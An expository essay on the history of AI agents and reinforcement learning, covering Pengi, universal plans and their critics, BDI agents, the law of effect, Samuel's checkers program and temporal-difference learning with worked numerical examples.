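Philip Agre and Chapman's *Pengi* (1987) instead presented a program that played a video game without an explicit model of the world. In the game, which Spector describes in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it, and both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide. The program kept track of things by their relation to what it was doing. For example, it could respond to "the bee that is chasing me" without recording which bee this was or where all the others were.

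Agre and Chapman (1988) accepted that people make plans, but in *What are plans for?* they distinguished executing a plan, as a computer executes a program, from using one, as a person uses spoken directions. Someone told to turn left after the church still has to recognise the church, wait for traffic and walk around a puddle. A plan can leave most of this out because the person following it can improvise.

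Chapman complained that people wrongly called Pengi reactive. Its visual system kept some information from one moment to the next, so Pengi could respond differently to identical sensor readings. Pengi therefore falls outside the strict definition of a reactive system, and most of the interesting robots of the period are similarly borderline.

### What creatures without concepts cannot do

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) took Brooks's challenge to be the idea that 97% of human activity is concept-free, and he accepted part of it. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for example, doesn't need to look ahead, because they can tell from the pieces on the table whether one fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one. Kirsh called such behaviour "situation-determined" and thought Brooks was right to find out how much of it there is.

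Other activities depend on things the creature can't currently perceive. Kirsh's examples include predicting what other agents will do, taking precautions against a distant danger, following advice and solving problems such as how much paper a parcel needs. Someone making tea for guests may be able to pour and stir without concepts, but needs them to get the right things onto the tray, because that involves working out how many cups and biscuits to bring and whether everything will stay upright on the way to the parlour.

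Kirsh's main argument was that a creature that runs on perception alone can prepare for the future only if the present contains some sign of it. A simple internal state helps when what comes next is predictable, but not when the same present could lead to several futures that call for different actions. Brooks could reply that thinking is too slow to keep up with a changing world. Kirsh answered that speakers choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds, and that this surely involves concepts.

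I find Kirsh's case convincing as a limit on Herbert, though it doesn't vindicate STRIPS.

Kirsh defined having a concept as being able to recognise a property that different things share and to consider whether other things have it. He accepted that a machine might do this without manipulating symbols.

Oren Etzioni objected to a different part of Brooks's programme, the insistence on robots. Etzioni's *Intelligence without Robots* argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for people who want to study complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them take less money, effort and expertise. These environments also suit Brooks's advice to consult the world instead of relying on a stored copy of it. For example, a program can list the files in a folder before deleting one, as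 agents that operate computers do today.

### A reaction for every situation

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed doing all the planning in advance. A classical planner produces a sequence of actions from the current state to the goal. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* explains that a universal plan instead assigns an action to every possible state, and after each step the machine looks up what to do next.

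The box problem shows how this works. The robot, B and C can each be at any of four places, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 situations. Five rules are enough to fill in the whole table:

- If C is at c and the robot is elsewhere, go to c.
- If C and the robot are both at c, push C to b.
- If C is away from c, B is not at k and the robot is not with B, go to B.
- If C is away from c, B is not at k and the robot is with B, push B to k.
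- If C is away from c and B is at k, do nothing.

A robot with this table never needs to replan, even if someone moves the boxes, because the table already has an entry for every situation. But the table grows quickly. With ten places, ten boxes and a robot, there are 10<sup>11</sup> situations, or a hundred billion.

Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that this growth of the table makes the approach hopeless for problems of an interesting size. Suppose a machine has n sensors, each reading yes or no, and can only stop or go. There are 2<sup>n</sup> possible combinations of readings, and the table needs one bit for each. In Ginsberg's view, a machine must think about what it observes before it acts.

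| Sensors | Situations | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 20 | About 1 million | 131 kilobytes |
| 30 | About 1.1 billion | 134 megabytes |
| 50 | About 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 141 terabytes |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> terabytes |

The five rules compress the 64 situations, but most tables can't be compressed much. With 20 sensors, a table has 1,048,576 bits, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> different tables. Fewer than 2<sup>1,048,566</sup> descriptions are more than ten bits shorter than the table. Each description can stand for only one table, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

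Chapman replied that the same argument would prove vision impossible, since a picture has a huge number of pixels and an arbitrary function of them would need an exponentially large circuit. Useful tasks are not arbitrary functions. For example, with 20 yes-or-no sensors, the right rule might be to stop whenever the front one reads yes. The other 19 make a table of every combination of readings about half a million times longer, but the rule stays the same length.

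Chapman took up Ginsberg's example of stacking lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake" and wrote a program, Blockhead, that could copy any stack of blocks. A problem with 45 blocks had 45!, or about 10<sup>56</sup>, arrangements, and Blockhead acted correctly in all of them using a central circuit of 152 logic gates. It kept a visual marker on the block to copy, found another block with the same letter, moved anything on top of that block to the table, and added the block to the new stack. Then it moved the marker up one block and repeated these steps until the marker reached empty space, without having to represent how the irrelevant blocks were arranged.

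The 152 gates don't include the visual system, which did much of the processing and read block positions directly from the simulation. The markers also served as memory, so Blockhead's actions didn't depend only on its current sensor readings. Still, the example shows that the number of situations alone is a poor measure of how hard it is to act well in them.

Schoppers's answer, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, appeared in the same winter 1989 issue of AI Magazine, along with a further reply by Ginsberg. According to *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000), the defence relied largely on the observation that planning problems have structure. Ginsberg noted that Schoppers seemed to expect complete accuracy, while Agre, Chapman and Nilsson, among others, settled for an approximation of a complete table.

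Ginsberg was right about tables in general, but the tables people want are unusual, as his critics said, because they have structure that makes them small. Someone still has to find that structure. Chapman found it by hand in a day, for a problem he called trivial. By 1994, researchers were working on compiling reactive systems automatically from task descriptions and on learning algorithms to improve them (Weld, 1994, *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*).

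### A goal that only the designer represented

The five-rule table does not mark "B at k and C away from c" as desirable. The entries for those situations specify only that the robot should do nothing, which an entry might also specify for a robot with a flat battery. The designer used a representation of the goal to work out the entries but did not include it in the robot.

The robot with the table can nevertheless pursue that goal more persistently than Shakey. Whenever someone moves box B from k back to a after the job is finished, the robot goes to a and pushes B to k again. Shakey leaves the box at a unless someone gives it the task again, because STRIPS has completed its plan and its monitor checks for problems only after each step of a plan.

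The planner does better when the goal changes. If the owner wants B at a instead, STRIPS needs only a new goal statement and can reuse its descriptions of going and pushing. The table will keep sending B to k until someone recomputes it. An explicit goal makes a system easier to redirect, but a system can steer reliably toward a result without one.

### Agents that are both reactive and proactive

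Many researchers responded to the dispute by combining a planner with a reactive system. Chapman thought this combined the worst features of both, since planning required too much computation and reactive systems were "inherently myopic". The combination still became a standard approach in the 1990s, partly because designers found ways to deliberate with less computation.

One of these was the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are its current information about the world, its desires are the results it might try to bring about, and its intentions are the ones it has committed to. The design drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions save people from constantly reconsidering what to do. A typical BDI agent has a library of prewritten plans, each labelled with its goal and the conditions in which it applies. The agent updates its beliefs, chooses a suitable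 plan, carries out a step and checks whether anything important has changed.

For example, a delivery robot may intend to take a parcel to an office upstairs. If the lift breaks, the robot keeps the intention and switches to a plan that uses a ramp. If the recipient has moved to another building, it drops the intention. Choosing how often the robot should reconsider is difficult. If it never does, it may keep waiting for a broken lift, but reconsidering after every metre may take up most of its time.

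Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings gave the compromise its best-known statement in 1995. According to *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025), they required an intelligent agent to act without direct human control, respond promptly to changes (reactivity), take the initiative in pursuing its goals (proactivity), and interact with other agents or people. "Reactive" had changed from a name for systems without plans to a property that a good planner should also have. Contrasting reactive AI with proactive AI makes little sense under this definition, because an agent needs to be both.

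Botti traces the word "agentic" to social psychology in the 1970s and credits Albert Bandura's 1986 book *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* with popularizing it. Bandura used it for people's capacity to act intentionally and exercise control over their lives. Stanley Milgram, in his work on obedience, had used "agentic state" for almost the opposite, the condition of a person who sees themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. Both senses suit software that takes initiative on a user's behalf, although Botti traces the current term to Bandura's.

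Botti complains that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for what researchers already called intelligent agents, and "multiagentic AI" for what they called multi-agent systems. By the time the new terms appeared, the field had conferences and journals, standards for communication between agents dating from 1996, and decades of work on negotiation, trust and coordination. Botti worries that developers who don't know this literature will solve the same problems again.

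Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, agree about the terminology but identify a difference in how the systems work. Programmers explicitly wrote the beliefs, goals and plans of traditional agents. Agents built on language models get much of their behaviour from what the model learned in training, together with prompts, memory and tools. They can coordinate in ordinary language, which is more flexible but more ambiguous than the formal languages traditional agents used.

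Botti is right that the vocabulary is old, and the work on coordination seems especially worth reusing. But the 1990s definitions described properties that programmers knew how to build in, whereas developers now have to test whether a trained model has them. Someone can find out what a BDI agent is trying to do by looking up its current intention in the program. They can also look up a language-model agent's instructions, but they still have to find out whether it will follow them.

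## Learning from consequences instead of correct answers

Brooks decided how Herbert should react to a can, and Chapman worked out Blockhead's rules by hand. A machine that learns needs less from its designer, but it still needs feedback. In supervised learning, the feedback is a correct answer. Each training example has a label with the output the system should have produced, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward, which only scores how well things went. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with Barto and Sutton, Sutton calls rewards "evaluative" feedback, as opposed to "instructive" feedback about what the learner should have done.

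In a 2019 article for AI Magazine, a personal history of the field, Barto compares the source of a reward to a film critic. A critic can dislike a film without knowing how the director could have improved it, and could even rate it by watching only the audience's faces. Barto thinks the brain faces a similar situation. Patterns of firing neurons move a complicated system of muscles and joints, and one can judge whether the hand reached the cup without knowing which neurons fired.

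### One problem, learned both ways

Suppose a café's coffee machine can grind beans coarse, medium or fine, and customers like medium best. The machine starts without this information, and at first it grinds coarse 60% of the time and medium and fine 20% each.

In one version, a barista tells the machine the right setting after each cup. The machine then moves each of its current percentages halfway toward the right answer, which is 100% medium.

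| | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting percentages | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Right answer | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Error | −60 | +80 | −20 |
| After one correction | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| After two corrections | 15 | 80 | 5 |

The correction is the same whichever setting the machine used, so the machine becomes more likely to choose medium even if it has never tried it. It could even learn without making any coffee, from a list of settings that the barista wrote last year, but somebody has to know the right setting.

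In the other version, customers rate each cup out of 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose coarse always gets 4, medium 8 and fine 6. The customers don't need to know which setting the machine used, or even that it has a grinder. For each setting, the machine keeps an estimate of the rating it will get, starting at 0. After each cup, it updates the estimate for the setting it used:

new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (rating − old estimate)

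The ½ is the step size, which controls how quickly the machine learns. The formula also contains an error, but it is the error in predicting the rating. The machine can't calculate the error in its setting, because nobody has told it the right setting.

Suppose the machine happens to grind the first cup coarse. It gets a 4, and the estimate for coarse rises to 2. If the machine always chose the setting with the highest estimate, it would now grind coarse forever. The estimate for coarse would approach 4, which is accurate, but the machine would never learn that medium gets 8. The rating of 4 doesn't reveal the mistake, since 4 might be the best any setting can get. The machine therefore has to explore, which means trying settings other than the one that has the highest estimate.

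| Cup | Setting | Rating | Estimate for coarse | Estimate for medium | Estimate for fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coarse | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Coarse, the best so far | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Fine, to explore | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Medium, to explore | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Medium, the best so far | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | Medium, the best so far | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

By the sixth cup, the machine ranks medium highest, but it has served three customers worse coffee. Its estimate for fine is still half the true rating, so it would need more cups to rank them reliably. Real customers also disagree with each other, which would slow learning further. Barto accepts that reinforcement learning deserved its reputation for being slower than supervised learning.

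A machine can explore without choosing at random. If all three estimates start at 10, the first cup at each setting lowers that setting's estimate, so a machine that always picks the highest estimate will try all three. After one cup of each, the estimates are 7 for coarse, 9 for medium and 8 for fine, and the machine uses medium from then on.

### The law of effect

Psychologists described this kind of learning in animals long before anyone built it into a machine. Sutton and Barto trace the idea to Alexander Bain, who wrote in the 1850s about learning by "groping and experiment", and to Conway Lloyd Morgan, who used the term "trial and error" in 1894 for animal behaviour he observed. In 1911, Edward Thorndike stated it as the law of effect. If satisfaction follows an animal's response to a situation, the response becomes more firmly connected with that situation and more likely when the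 situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Thorndike later revised the law, partly because rewards and punishments turned out to work differently. Learning theorists have debated it since, but it is still widely accepted as a basic principle behind much behaviour.

Alan Turing designed a machine along these lines in 1948. It had a table of what to do in each situation, with some entries missing. When the machine came to a gap, it would tentatively fill the gap with a random choice. A "pain" signal would erase all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal would make them all permanent. This is cruder than the coffee machine's method, because a single pleasure signal could make a bad choice permanent along with the good one that led to the signal.

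Others soon built working systems. Claude Shannon demonstrated Theseus, a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze by trial and error. The mechanism for remembering the route, which used magnets and relays, was under the maze floor rather than in the mouse. In 1954, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned from rewards. In the same year, Marvin Minsky's doctoral dissertation described an analogue machine made of parts he called SNARCs, short for Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators.

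Near the end of their 1954 paper, Farley and Clark hoped that such networks would learn to classify patterns and generalise to new ones, and their next paper, in 1955, switched entirely to this subject. A network can learn to classify patterns without rewards, because someone can sort the training patterns and give it the right answers. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron and the ADALINE, by Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, were both neural networks that learned this way.

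### Two meanings of "error"

When Barto and Sutton read this early work in the late 1970s, they were surprised to find that researchers who meant to study trial and error had studied error correction instead. In 1960, for example, Widrow and Hoff compared their method to a boss who "continually seeks a better worker by trial and error experimentation". But their ADALINE calculates the difference between its output and the right output, then changes its weights to reduce that difference, much as the coffee machine does with the barista's corrections. Barto blames the confusion on the word "error", which means a measured distance from a known answer in error correction but only that an attempt went badly in "trial and error". He thinks "evaluation" or "test" would have been a better word.

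Two attempts to balance a pole on a moving cart show why the difference matters. In 1964, Widrow and Smith trained a controller using a teacher that could already balance the pole. In 1968, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers gave their program, BOXES, only a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, so it could learn to balance the pole even if nobody knew how.

Michie had earlier built MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each position had its own matchbox, containing beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. To choose a move, Michie drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, he rewarded the machine by adding beads to the boxes it had used or punished it by removing beads, which made the moves in a winning game more likely next time.

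In 1973, Widrow also worked with Gupta and Maitra on real trial-and-error learning. They changed the ADALINE's rule so that it could learn from success and failure, and showed how it could learn to play blackjack. They called this "learning with a critic" instead of "learning with a teacher". Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program was another exception, and it also dealt with delayed rewards. Outside AI, engineers studied simple machines that learned which of several levers paid out most often, and economists began using psychologists' models of learning in 1973.

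Within AI, however, Sutton and Barto say that such research became rare in the 1960s and 1970s, partly because of the confusion over "error". Most AI researchers had also turned to planners and other symbolic programs, and considered trial and error a generally weak method. Sutton and Barto are credited with ending this neglect and might be expected to exaggerate it, but readers can check Widrow and Hoff's analogy and Farley and Clark's change of subject in print.

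### Neurons that seek pleasure

As an undergraduate at Stanford in the mid-1970s, Sutton read everything the library had on learning and machine intelligence. According to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, he was disappointed that most of it was about recognising patterns, since he knew from psychology that animals do things to get rewards. The only writer he found who focused on rewards was Harry Klopf, a scientist at a US Air Force laboratory. Sutton wrote to him, they met for lunch, and in 1978 Sutton joined a project at the University of Massachusetts that was testing Klopf's ideas. Barto had arrived a year earlier. The Air Force and later the National Science Foundation funded the work for five years and expected little more than a report.

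Klopf proposed that each neuron is a hedonist, for which excitatory signals act as rewards and inhibitory signals as punishments. The law of effect would then apply to the neuron's connections. For example, if a neuron fired and excitation followed, the connections that had made it fire would grow stronger.

Klopf also disagreed with biologists' emphasis on homeostasis, the tendency of living things to keep conditions constant. As Barto explains in the Communications of the ACM interview, Klopf thought that intelligence is about maximising something, not keeping it the same. This differs considerably from the 1943 account of purpose, which was based on closing the gap between the present state and a final one. A thermostat stops heating once the room reaches 20 degrees, but the coffee machine that learns from ratings has no target, so it would switch to a new setting if that setting earned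 a 9.

Barto and Sutton's job was to find out whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing. They concluded that AI researchers had mostly neglected learning by trial and error, and they spent much of the next few years showing that it differed from supervised learning.

The hypothesis about neurons now has some evidence as well. Barto describes a 2018 experiment by Athalye and colleagues, who monitored groups of neurons in mice. Whenever a group produced a chosen pattern of activity, the researchers triggered the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. The monitored neurons then produced that pattern more and more often. Klopf would have predicted this result, but Barto acknowledges that it can be explained without a law of effect inside each neuron. The revival of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on Klopf's hypothesis, because a machine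 can learn from rewards even if its individual parts don't.

### Selection, search and evolution

Barto describes supervised learning as instructional and reinforcement learning as selectional. A selectional learner has to come up with alternatives, try them, and keep the ones that turn out well. The way it chooses what to try can be very sophisticated, but it must not fully know the outcome beforehand, because then it would have nothing to discover.

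This makes reinforcement learning sound like search, which AI programs had done since the 1950s. Barto agrees that trial and error is a kind of search but says it also involves memory. Suppose the café switches between dark beans, which taste best on medium, and light beans, which taste best on fine. A program that only searched would have to start again each time the beans changed. The learning machine can keep separate estimates for dark and light beans, so after enough cups it hardly needs to search. Thorndike called this "learning by selecting and connecting", because the animal selects a response and connects it with a situation. Barto compares it to memoization, a programming technique that saves the result of a calculation so the program can look it up later. The finished table of settings looks a lot like one of Schoppers's universal plans, except that the machine filled it in from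 experience.

Evolution also works by selection, and programmers have copied it. An evolutionary version of the café might run twenty machines for a week, each with a fixed setting for every type of bean, then make slightly altered copies of the machine with the best total rating. None of the machines would learn during the week. Sutton and Barto object that this ignores useful information about which situations came up and what the system did in them. If a machine scored best because of its setting for dark beans, its copies would still inherit any bad setting it had for light beans. They would also inherit its setting for decaf, even if nobody had ordered decaf all week.

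Sutton and Barto accept that evolutionary methods can do well when good policies are common or easy to find, or when there is plenty of time to search. These methods also have an advantage when the learner can't observe everything relevant about its situation. For example, a coffee machine that can't tell dark beans from light ones would lump their ratings together, whereas an evolutionary method compares only each policy's total rating.

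### Does all learning need trial and error?

"Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away", a 1975 essay reprinted in *Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1981), argues that any adequate psychology must include some version of the law of effect. Psychologists can't explain intelligence by saying that something intelligent inside the head is in charge, because they would then have to explain that thing's intelligence. Darwin showed how well-designed wings could arise without a designer. The law of effect does the same for behaviour, since it requires only that responses vary and that their consequences make some of them more common.

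Dennett thought that behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner had nevertheless failed to explain all learning in this way. In their account, an animal has to act before it can learn from the result, whereas people, and even monkeys, often think of a good action before they try anything. Behaviourists tended to explain such cases by assuming a similar past experience, for which they had no evidence. Dennett proposed instead that the testing could happen inside the animal. A creature with an "inner environment" that rejects bad options could learn faster and with less danger. He saw the same arrangement in AI programs that use generate-and-test, where one part proposes solutions and another accepts or rejects them.

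He then argued that learning is impossible without generate-and-test. When a system learns, it acquires a new design, and the information that picks out this design has to come from somewhere:

- If all of it comes from outside, as when a programmer rewrites the system, then the system hasn't redesigned itself.
- If the old design already guaranteed the change, then nothing new has happened, and one has to explain where the old design came from.
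- Otherwise, the change depends partly on something arbitrary, such as a random event inside the system or an input that nobody planned. Arbitrary changes will do better than chance only if the system can reject the bad ones, so it has to generate and test.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, offers classical conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov studied in dogs, as a counterexample. A dog that regularly hears a bell before it gets food begins to salivate at the bell. The dog already salivates at food, and it learns only that the bell predicts food. It doesn't try several responses to the bell and keep the one that works best.

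A simple mechanism can produce this kind of learning. Suppose one neuron responds to food, another responds to the bell, and both connect to a third that causes salivation. At first, only the food neuron can make the third one fire. If the bell and the food repeatedly occur together, the bell neuron is active while the third one fires, and their connection grows stronger until the bell alone causes salivation. An animal that couldn't tell good outcomes from bad ones could still learn this way.

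Godfrey-Smith also thinks that classical conditioning probably evolved first. A 2013 review of learning in invertebrates found it in a very wide range of animals, including a worm with 302 neurons and possibly a sea anemone. Researchers have reported learning from rewards in fewer groups. Bees and crabs can do it, for example, but there are no such reports for spiders or wasps, which can both learn by classical conditioning. Godfrey-Smith cautions that a missing report may only mean that nobody ran the right experiment. Some specialists doubt that one can cleanly separate the two kinds of learning. An animal that presses a lever for food might be learning that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as a bell does.

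Dennett could reply that natural selection gave dogs both their response to food and their ability to connect a bell with it. Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection comes first in this sense. But selection explains how dogs became able to learn, not what happens when a particular dog learns the connection. Dennett's claim covers that learning too, because he said that every process of real learning involves generate-and-test.

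The coffee machine that learns from the barista is also a problem for Dennett's argument, because it improves without testing any settings. Dennett could reply that the barista redesigned the machine, but if the machine can generalise, it may choose well for beans the barista never mentioned. His argument works better as a claim about cases where neither a teacher nor a regular pattern in the world supplies the answer.

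### From the margins to the Turing Award

Confusion was one reason supervised learning stayed popular for so long, and speed was another. Barto tells Communications of the ACM that he was excited to use reinforcement learning to train multilayer neural networks before researchers had backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. Backpropagation turned out to be much faster. This makes sense because a correct answer contains more information than a score, and it would be strange to ignore an available answer.

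Reinforcement learning had early successes. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon played more than a million games of backgammon against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. But Barto wrote in 2019 that the field had remained on the margin of AI until relatively recently.

ACM (2025), the computer science society that gives the Turing Award, dates the major practical advances in reinforcement learning to the previous fifteen years, when researchers combined it with deep neural networks. Its most prominent example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017. Such programs also use backpropagation, the method that had displaced reinforcement learning in the 1980s. ACM also mentions ChatGPT, whose second phase of training used reinforcement learning based on people's judgements.

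In March 2025, ACM named Barto and Sutton the winners of the 2024 award, which comes with $1 million. Its announcement said that other researchers had cited their textbook more than 75,000 times. That figure is good evidence of the field's eventual size, but it covers all the years since 1998, so it doesn't show when the field grew. Barto told Communications of the ACM that he and Sutton had "had the luxury of being able to be unfashionable", and that he found the field's current popularity astounding.

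## How far ahead consequences count

A coffee machine that learns from customers' ratings gets each rating within minutes. The Spanish tutor gives eighty-four lessons before it gets an exam mark, and a chess player can lose because of a move made two hours earlier. When delays are this long, someone has to decide how much a later reward should count, and the system has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to it.

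### Four meanings of "horizon"

Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least four different things:

- How steeply the system discounts later rewards. For example, a tutor might count a point gained in twelve weeks as half a point gained tonight.
- How long an episode lasts. The tutor's episode ends with the exam, so its return is the same whether or not the learner remembers any Spanish a year later.
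- How long a task the system can finish, which researchers often express as the time a skilled person would need. A tutor built for a twelve-week course may still start repeating itself in week three.
- Whether learning carries over between episodes. A tutor may teach its fiftieth learner better than its first, or it may start every course with the same policy.

A system can have several time horizons of different lengths. Sutton and Barto describe a simulated glider that Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola trained to gain height in rising air. Each training flight was an episode of two and a half minutes, or 150 steps at one decision per second. The discount factor was 0.98, which halves the weight of a reward after about 34 seconds. Learning carried over between flights, and the glider needed a few hundred of them to become good. These settings don't determine how long the trained glider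 can stay up, so that has to be tested by flying it.

### Discounting

To calculate the discounted return, one multiplies each reward by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay and adds up the results:

G = R<sub>1</sub> + γR<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>R<sub>3</sub> + γ<sup>3</sup>R<sub>4</sub> + …

Here R<sub>1</sub> is the reward immediately after the action. If γ is 0, only R<sub>1</sub> counts and the system is myopic. Myopia does no harm when actions affect only the immediate reward, as with a coffee machine whose customers never come back. If γ is 1, all rewards count equally. This works when episodes end, but in a task that never ends the total can be infinite.

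Suppose the tutor makes one choice a week. It can give a lesson of restaurant dialogues, which earns a reward of 1 now, or a lesson on irregular verbs, which earns a reward of 3 in twelve weeks. The delayed reward is worth 3 × γ<sup>12</sup> now.

| γ | Weight after twelve steps | Value of the verb lesson | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.85 | Dialogues |
| 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.97 | Dialogues |
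| 0.92 | 0.37 | 1.10 | Verbs |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.62 | Verbs |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 2.66 | Verbs |

The two lessons are equally good when γ<sup>12</sup> is one third, that is, when γ is about 0.913. A small change in γ around that value reverses the tutor's choice, even though the learner, the lessons and the exam stay the same.

The length of a step matters just as much. If the tutor chooses every evening instead of every week, the exam is eighty-four steps away. With γ still at 0.95, the verb lesson is worth only 0.04. To keep the weekly tutor's preferences, the nightly one needs a γ of about 0.993. We therefore can't tell from the discount factor alone how far-sighted a system is in days or years.

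A common rule of thumb is that a system looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. This number is the discounted total of a reward of 1 on every step forever, and it is 10 for a γ of 0.9, 20 for 0.95 and 100 for 0.99. But rewards further away still count. With γ at 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps keeps 35% of its weight, and the weekly tutor would choose the verb lesson if it were worth more than about 3.5. Unless γ is 0, a large enough reward can make up for any fixed delay.

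Discounting also rewards a system for finishing sooner. Sutton and Barto describe an exercise in which a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 on every other step, without discounting. The robot shows no improvement because every escape earns 1, whether it takes ten steps or a thousand. With γ at 0.9, an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.39 and one on the twentieth only 0.14. A designer can get a similar effect without discounting by giving the robot a reward of −1 for every step it spends in the maze.

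### Credit assignment

After winning a game of checkers, a learning program has to decide which moves to make more often. Some moves won the game, some made no difference, and some were mistakes that the opponent failed to punish. In 1961, Marvin Minsky named this the credit assignment problem. Barto explains that it includes dividing credit or blame among a sequence of actions when the reward comes only later, perhaps at the end.

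Minsky accepted that giving every action an equal share of the credit can work when the actions contribute more or less independently. His example of failure was a program by Friedberg that was meant to learn to write very simple computer programs. It generated instructions at random, and whenever a program worked, each of its instructions became more likely to appear in the same place again. This took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction that adds two numbers is useful only if other instructions have put the right numbers in place, so rewarding it separately doesn't help much.

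Arthur Samuel's checkers program could learn after every move. It scored a position by a weighted sum of features, the most important of which was how many more pieces it had than its opponent. To choose a move, it searched ahead, scored the positions at the end of the search, and worked backward, assuming each side would make its best move. After both sides had moved, it searched again from the new position and adjusted its weights to bring the earlier position's score closer to the score from the new search.

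Suppose Samuel's program scores a position as even, but two moves later its search shows that it will lose a piece. The earlier score was probably too high, and the program can lower it without waiting for the game to end. Sutton's *Introduction* says the program handled delayed reward much as researchers still did in 1992.

Samuel's method had an important omission: it took no account of who had won. Sutton and Barto point out that it had no rewards and treated the final positions of games like any others. A program that gave every position the same score would have met the method's aim perfectly, because each score would match the next. Samuel saw this danger and tried to prevent it by fixing a large weight on the number of pieces. Even so, the program sometimes got worse during long training against itself, and Samuel had to reset its largest adjustable weight to zero to get it improving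 again. It eventually became a better-than-average player, which fairly good amateurs described as "tricky but beatable".

### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, keeps Samuel's method of correcting one prediction by a later one and ties the predictions to actual rewards. The system stores a value for each state, meaning each situation it can be in. The value is its estimate of the return from that point on. After each step, it updates the value of the state it has just left:

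new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of next state − old value)

Here α is the step size, like the ½ in the coffee machine's formula. The part in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which measures how much the prediction has changed now that the system has observed one more step.

Suppose a learner of Spanish always goes through three states, A (beginner), B (intermediate) and C (ready for the exam), and then passes the exam, which gives the only reward, 1. Let γ be 1 and α be ½, and let all three values start at 0. The correct value of each state is 1, because the reward always comes.

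In the first episode, the step from A to B changes nothing, since the reward and B's value are both 0. The same is true of the step from B to C. The step from C to the end brings the reward, so C's value rises halfway from 0 to 1.

In the second episode, A's value again stays the same, because B's value is still 0 when A is updated. B leads to C, whose value is now 0.5, so B's value rises halfway to that, to 0.25. C's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, halfway to 1.

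In the third episode, A's value rises for the first time, from 0 to 0.125, which is halfway to B's 0.25. B's value moves halfway from 0.25 to 0.75, reaching 0.5, and C's moves halfway from 0.75 to 1, reaching 0.875.

A simpler method is to wait for the final result and then move the value of every state halfway toward it.

| After episode | A | B | C | Every state, if the system waits for the result |
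|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

In this example, waiting is clearly better. But the example leaves out luck, and real learners sometimes fail an exam they were ready for.

Sutton and Barto use a small set of data to show how luck can affect a program's estimates. In a checkers version of their example, a program has been in position B eight times and won six of those games. It has been in position A only once, and that time it moved to B and lost. A program that waits for the result of each game and a temporal-difference learner that goes over the same games repeatedly would both value B at ¾. The first would value A at 0, because its only game from A was a loss. The temporal-difference learner would value A at ¾, because A led to B and the program usually wins from B. This is the more sensible estimate, since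 one loss from a good position is probably bad luck.

The argument assumes that B is the same position however the program got there. That's true in checkers but may be false for the tutor. "Intermediate" might cover both learners who have practised verbs and learners who have only practised ordering soup. Their chances in the exam differ, so B's value would be too low for some and too high for others. Sutton and Barto accept that learning from later predictions can hurt when the system's description of its situation leaves out something important.

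A system that learns from its next prediction can also learn before the final outcome is known. In one textbook example, a driver expects to get home in 30 minutes but is still in a traffic jam after 25, and now expects the rest of the trip to take another 25. The driver can already raise the original estimate toward 50 minutes. This matters most in tasks that take a very long time or never end. Temporal-difference methods, which learn this way, had usually learned faster on tasks involving chance than methods that wait for the final outcome, but as of 2018 nobody had proved that this holds in general.

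In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson applied the method to balancing a pole on a cart, the problem BOXES had been used on in 1968. Barto describes their program as an actor, which learned by trial and error which way to push the cart, and a critic, which learned to predict the penalty for dropping the pole. If a push led the critic to predict a worse outcome, the actor could use that change as an immediate penalty, even if the pole stayed up for several more seconds.

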